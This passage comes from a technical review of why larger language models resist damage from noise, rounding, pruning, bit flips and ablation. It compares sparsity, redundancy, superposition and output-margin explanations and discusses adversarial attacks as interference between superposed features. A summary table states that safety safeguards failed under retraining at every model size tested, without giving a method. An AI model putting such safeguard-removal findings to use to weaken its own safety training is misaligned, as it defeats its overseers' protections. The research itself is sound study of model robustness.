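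Models whose activation function produces exact zeros avoid this problem. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 82% of feed-forward activations were zero in a model with 162 million parameters and 93% in one with 8 billion. But the larger model mixes attention with Mamba layers, so size is not the only difference.

Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, made a cleaner comparison and found that size had almost no effect on sparsity. They trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters with similar ratios of width to depth, and measured how many neurons they could skip before perplexity rose by 1%. Models of all sizes approached a similar level of sparsity during training, although the smaller ones got there sooner. The rise in Gemma-3 may begin only in larger models, or it may come from some other difference between the Gemma-3 models. The larger ones are wider for their depth, but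 this is probably not the cause, because Luo and colleagues found that small models with a higher ratio of width to depth were less sparse.

Sparsity also depended on the amount of training data. Longer training made models less sparse with SiLU, an activation function common in current models, and more sparse with the older ReLU. If sparsity protects against noise, longer training should make SiLU models more sensitive to noise, which would fit the results on overtraining, and ReLU models less sensitive. Repeating the overtraining experiments with ReLU would test this.

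A more basic problem is that idle neurons don't lower the average damage. Suppose one layer has 100 neurons that each make a contribution of size 1 to an output, and another has 25 neurons that each make a contribution of size 2 and 75 that are idle. The squared contributions add up to 100 in both layers. Deleting a random neuron from the first layer always causes a squared error of 1. In the second layer, it causes no error three times out of four and a squared error of 4 otherwise, so the average is also 1. Gaussian noise on the neurons' outgoing weights also does equal damage in both layers if those weights have similar sizes.

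Sparsity therefore mainly affects how damage varies between runs. It fits the bit-flip experiments, in which most runs were nearly unharmed and a few collapsed. It also explains why pruning works well when the method deliberately removes idle parts. But it doesn't explain why larger models would lose less from noise on average.

Even for bit flips, size should have only a small effect. Critical sparsity rises from 47% in the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 61% in the one with 7 billion, which would make a flip about a quarter less likely to hit a weight attached to an active neuron. The smaller model failed only twice in Liu and Chen's test, far too few failures to detect such a difference.

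### Backups and averaging

Redundancy can protect a model in two ways. One is backup, where one part takes over when another fails. The other is averaging, where many parts share a job all the time and their independent errors partly cancel.

If a model has backups, damaging several parts together should reduce its performance by more than the sum of the reductions from damaging each alone. This was true of the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small and their backups.

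This test works only if researchers measure the damage in logits. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and two unrelated heads each contribute 2 logits to that lead. Removing either head leaves the answer right, while removing both makes it wrong. The heads would look redundant if researchers measured only accuracy, even though their effects add.

Backups are not a promising explanation for the size effect, because the larger Pythia models showed less self-repair after the same damage. Averaging is more promising. If k heads contribute equally to an output, and each contribution has an independent 10% error, the error in the total is 10%/√k. Gupta and colleagues counted 98 name-copying heads in the smallest Pythia model they tested and 389 in the largest, so under these assumptions the errors would be 1.0% and 0.5%.

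A test of joint damage would not detect averaging, because losing two such heads does exactly twice as much damage as losing one. Averaging also does not reduce an error that all the heads share, such as one from a damaged earlier layer. A better test would add independent noise to each head and check whether the error in their combined output shrinks as the number of heads grows.

### The local learning coefficient

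A model can also be redundant in a broader sense, if many slightly different settings of its weights work equally well. The local learning coefficient, written λ, describes how quickly the region of good settings shrinks when the standard for "good" gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the model's own. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

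V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

where c is a constant. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so a low λ means that many settings remain good even under a strict standard.

Three models with two weights each show what λ can and cannot distinguish:

- If the loss is w₁² + w₂², both weights matter separately. The good region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is w₁², the second weight is unused. The good region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2.
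- If the loss is (w₁ + w₂)², either weight can make up for a change in the other. The good region is a diagonal strip, and λ is again 1/2.

The second case illustrates sparsity and the third redundancy, but both have the same λ. A low λ therefore shows that a model has spare capacity, but not whether that capacity comes from sparsity or redundancy.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to rounding. A coarse grid of permitted values is enough if the good region is large. For a model with N parameters, they estimate the number of bits needed per weight as

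b ≈ (λ/N) · log₂(1/ε).

The effect of size therefore depends on λ per parameter. A model with ten times as many parameters but only five times the λ would need half as many bits per weight for the same rise in loss.

They tested the connection on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints from different stages of training. For each checkpoint, they estimated λ and found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 nats. Over much of training, this number rose almost linearly with λ (R² values of about 0.98). Models with a higher λ also generally tolerated less noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. The pattern was less clear for noise of a fixed size, probably because the weights themselves changed in size during training.

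These results fit the finding that longer training makes models more sensitive, but they are weaker evidence that λ is the cause than the straight lines suggest. Both λ and the number of levels rise during training, and plotting the levels against training steps gives similar curves. The formula also predicts that bits grow in proportion to λ, but the straight lines show the number of levels, which doubles with each added bit. The formula is also for small losses, but a rise of 0.5 nats increases perplexity by 65%.

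Urdshals and colleagues do not report whether λ per parameter falls with model size, and their estimates would be hard to compare across sizes. The estimation method takes many small random steps around the trained weights, and the learning rate for these steps was over 300 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. They say the estimates are sensitive to such settings and may be biased.

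### Interference in wide and narrow layers

A network that uses superposition has to deal with interference between its features. It can remove small interference with a threshold, for example with a neuron that stays off until its input is large enough. The same threshold would remove small disturbances from other sources, such as rounded weights. In this account, tolerance of damage is a side effect of removing interference.

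Shi and colleagues describe two rarely active features that share a single dimension. A decoder with a threshold can recover almost all of the variation in both features, while one without a threshold misses at least half in each.

Width could matter because random directions overlap less in wider layers. In a layer of width m, two random directions have a typical overlap of √(1/m). If 50 features are active with a strength of 1, and their overlaps with another feature vary randomly in sign, the total interference is about √(50/m). Suppose the network treats a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5. The table uses the widths of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the last row adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every reading.

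| | Width 896 | Width 3,584 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical interference | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Inactive features that read as active | 1.7% | 0.001% |
| The same, with added noise | 5.3% | 1.6% |

The wide layer makes about as many errors with the noise as the narrow layer makes without it. But it has this advantage only if the number of active features grows more slowly than the width. If 200 features were active in the wide layer, its interference would also be 0.24.

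Some evidence suggests that larger models don't use all of their extra width. Szatkowski and colleagues estimated the effective rank of activations, roughly the number of directions that carry much of the variation. Effective rank fell as a share of the available dimensions as model size increased in Gemma-3 and Llama-3. However, effective rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the sample, so part of the fall could come from measuring wide layers with too few tokens.

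Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that overlap shrinks as width grows. They compared the directions that represent different tokens in the output matrix, in four model families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. In their toy model with strong superposition, the loss also fell as 1/m and rose in proportion to the number of active features. Both results match the calculation above, since squaring √(50/m) gives 50/m. In the real models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91.

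Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the measurement doesn't show that training arranged the directions to reduce overlap. It also covers only the output matrix, not the features in earlier layers. Since the larger models were generally deeper as well as wider, width may not account for all of the improvement in loss. Liu and colleagues did not damage any of the models, so it is still an inference that less interference makes a model more robust.

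In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) increased the number of neurons in small networks while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. In one task, a network with eight neurons had to recognize eight combinations of four inputs each, and it reached 78.7% accuracy. When they doubled the neurons, accuracy rose to 88.7% if they divided the connections at random, and to 99.4% if they kept the inputs of each combination together. More neurons helped because fewer features had to share each one.

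A similar comparison could test whether superposition explains robustness. It would use two language models with the same number of parameters and the same training data, one wide and shallow, the other narrow and deep. If robustness depends on interference, the wide model should tolerate more noise per layer. If it depends only on the number of parameters, both models should tolerate the same amount.

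### A test for feature-specific error correction

A threshold that removes interference must still let real features through. A network that uses superposition should therefore respond more strongly to a push along one feature's direction than to a push of the same length along a mixture of two features' directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

To find directions that might be features, they averaged the difference in activations between pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these contrastive directions, for concepts, natural languages and programming languages. They then took pairs of directions with little overlap and rotated real activations towards each direction and towards mixtures of the two. For each rotation, they recorded the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest angle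 that took the activation off its plateau.

Let α₁ and α₂ be the angles for the two pure directions and α the angle for a mixture, with φ setting the proportions of the mixture. They fitted an exponent p so that

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

If p is 2, a mixture leaves the plateau as easily as the pure directions do, but if p is larger, it needs a larger perturbation. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, sin α is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for either direction alone. That factor is about 1.05 at p = 2.3 and 1.12 at p = 3.

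A natural dividing line is p = 2. At that value, the response depends only on squares and products of the push's components, as in the Hessian formula for small noise. Such a response has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the layer has dimensions, so it cannot single out the much larger number of features that superposition requires.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for contrastive directions, 2.19 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, and 2.16 for directions optimized for large effect. It was 2.02 for both random directions and differences between unrelated activations. Rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones gradually brought p down to about 2. The result for contrastive directions also held in the other five models.

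A p of 2.3 is a modest effect, since an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% longer. The true effect may be larger if the contrastive directions only roughly match the model's own features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions but 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also allow for other explanations. A model might have learned to be robust around familiar activations, or it might pull unusual activations back towards the kinds it normally computes. Either could produce plateaus without superposition, although the difference between feature directions and random ones would still need explaining. Their early attempts to find features by searching for directions with a high p also turned up some that did not otherwise behave like features.

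Comparing exponents across these six model families does not isolate the effect of size, and neither does comparing angles. Even if p rose with size within one family, that would not show that larger models tolerate more noise, because the formula divides by each direction's own plateau-breaking angle. Two models can therefore have the same p and plateaus of very different widths. In the toy network, p was highest when there were the most features per neuron. This suggests that if larger language models pack their features more densely, p should rise with size within a family.

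### Why directed damage gets through

Superposition could also explain why a model that tolerates random damage remains vulnerable to an attack. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that a threshold works only while the total interference stays small. Suppose an attacker activates 400 features by 0.1 each in the layer of width 896, and each feature typically overlaps with the target feature by 0.033. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the total is about 0.07, well below a threshold of 0.5. If the attacker chooses the signs so that the contributions add up, the total is 1.3. In the wider layer, that total is 0.67, which is still above the threshold.

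Gorton and Lewis tested this idea in toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. They varied superposition by changing how often features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes to their input, except for a dip where features came in opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist these attacks also reduced superposition. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed activations more accurately in attack-resistant versions of an image classifier, which Gorton and Lewis take as indirect evidence that those versions have less superposition.

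*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from toy models and vision transformers. Superposition was enough to make a network vulnerable in these experiments, but they do not show that it is necessary.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) measured superposition as the number of neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference, divided by the number it has. Adversarial training sometimes doubled this ratio on simple tasks, but could lower it by up to 60% on harder ones. Narrow networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them. A wide network can apparently become more robust while using more superposition, so the amount of superposition alone doesn't determine vulnerability. The arrangement of the features may matter too, as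 Gorton and Lewis suspect.

These attack experiments all changed the inputs to toy models or vision networks. They support the general idea that thresholds stop scattered errors better than coordinated ones, but they do not show whether this explains how a language model responds to a directed change in its weights.

### Wider output margins

A larger model might resist damage without any special internal protection. It usually has a lower loss, so it tends to give the correct next token a higher probability. A wider lead over the other tokens makes the same disturbance less likely to change the answer, as with refusals after rounding.

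Wider margins can also reduce the rise in loss. With two possible answers and a small random shift in the margin, of variance s², the expected rise in loss is about ½s² · p(1 − p), where p here is the probability of the right answer. This is 0.125s² when p is 50% and 0.024s² when p is 95%. Using perplexity instead of accuracy therefore doesn't remove the effect of margins.

Margins cannot explain all the results, because the confidence of the final answer cannot cause differences that appear before the output, such as the stronger amplification of rounding errors in the middle layers of smaller Qwen3 models.

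Overtraining is another problem for this explanation. Longer training lowers the loss, which should widen margins, but Springer and colleagues found that it made models more sensitive to noise. Something else must outweigh any benefit from wider margins.

Researchers could measure the contribution of margins by comparing large and small models only on questions where the right answer leads by the same amount before damage. If margins fully explain the difference in sensitivity, equal damage should flip the same share of these answers in large and small models.

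### Four explanations for eight experiments

The table compares each explanation with the main result of each kind of experiment. "Averaging" and "backups" are the two kinds of redundancy. The predictions from superposition assume that the number of active features grows more slowly than width.

| Experiment and result | Sparsity | Redundancy | Superposition | Wider margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
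| Activation shifts: larger models have sharper boundaries | No prediction | No prediction | Predicts plateaus, but not sharper boundaries | No prediction |
| Weight noise: larger models usually lose less | No prediction for average damage | Averaging predicts it | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Rounding: larger models lose less at 3 or 4 bits, given the same data | No prediction for average damage | Averaging predicts it | Predicts it | Predicts better scores, but not smaller errors in middle layers |
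| Pruning: larger models usually lose less, but critical weights remain | Predicts that most weights can go and a few cannot | Predicts the first part, fails on critical weights | No prediction | Predicts the first part, fails on critical weights |
| Ablation: larger Pythia models repair less | No prediction | Backups fail, averaging makes no prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Bit flips: rare collapses, with no clear fall in risk per flip in Qwen2.5 | Predicts rare collapses | Fails when one flip ruins a model | Predicts no protection from very large errors | Predicts no protection from very large errors |
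| Steering: the effect of size is mixed, and only a 70-billion-parameter model often restarts | No prediction | No prediction | Predicts that feature directions have an effect, but not the role of size | Fits weaker steering in larger Llama 2 models, fails in Pythia |
| Retraining: safeguards fail at every size tested | No prediction | Predicts no protection if retraining changes every copy | Predicts that coordinated changes get through | Predicts no protection if retraining continues long enough |

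Several of these explanations can be true together. Superposition depends on activation sparsity, because overlapping features would interfere too much if many were active at once. In the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis, superposition increased as features became less frequent.

At a fixed width, redundancy and superposition trade off against each other, because each extra copy of a feature takes up space that another feature could use. When Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with dropout, the estimated number of features fell by up to half. They suggest that the networks stored extra copies of some features, which protected those features from dropout but left less room for others. The effect was weaker in larger networks. A wider model has room for more copies and more features, so both redundancy and superposition could increase with size.

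Wider margins are compatible with all three explanations and may partly result from them, since a model with less interference can assign higher probability to its answers. Superposition and averaging together explain most of the results on small random errors, and sparsity helps explain the rare collapses. None of the four explanations accounts for why larger Pythia models repaired less, or why Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answers when smaller models almost never did.
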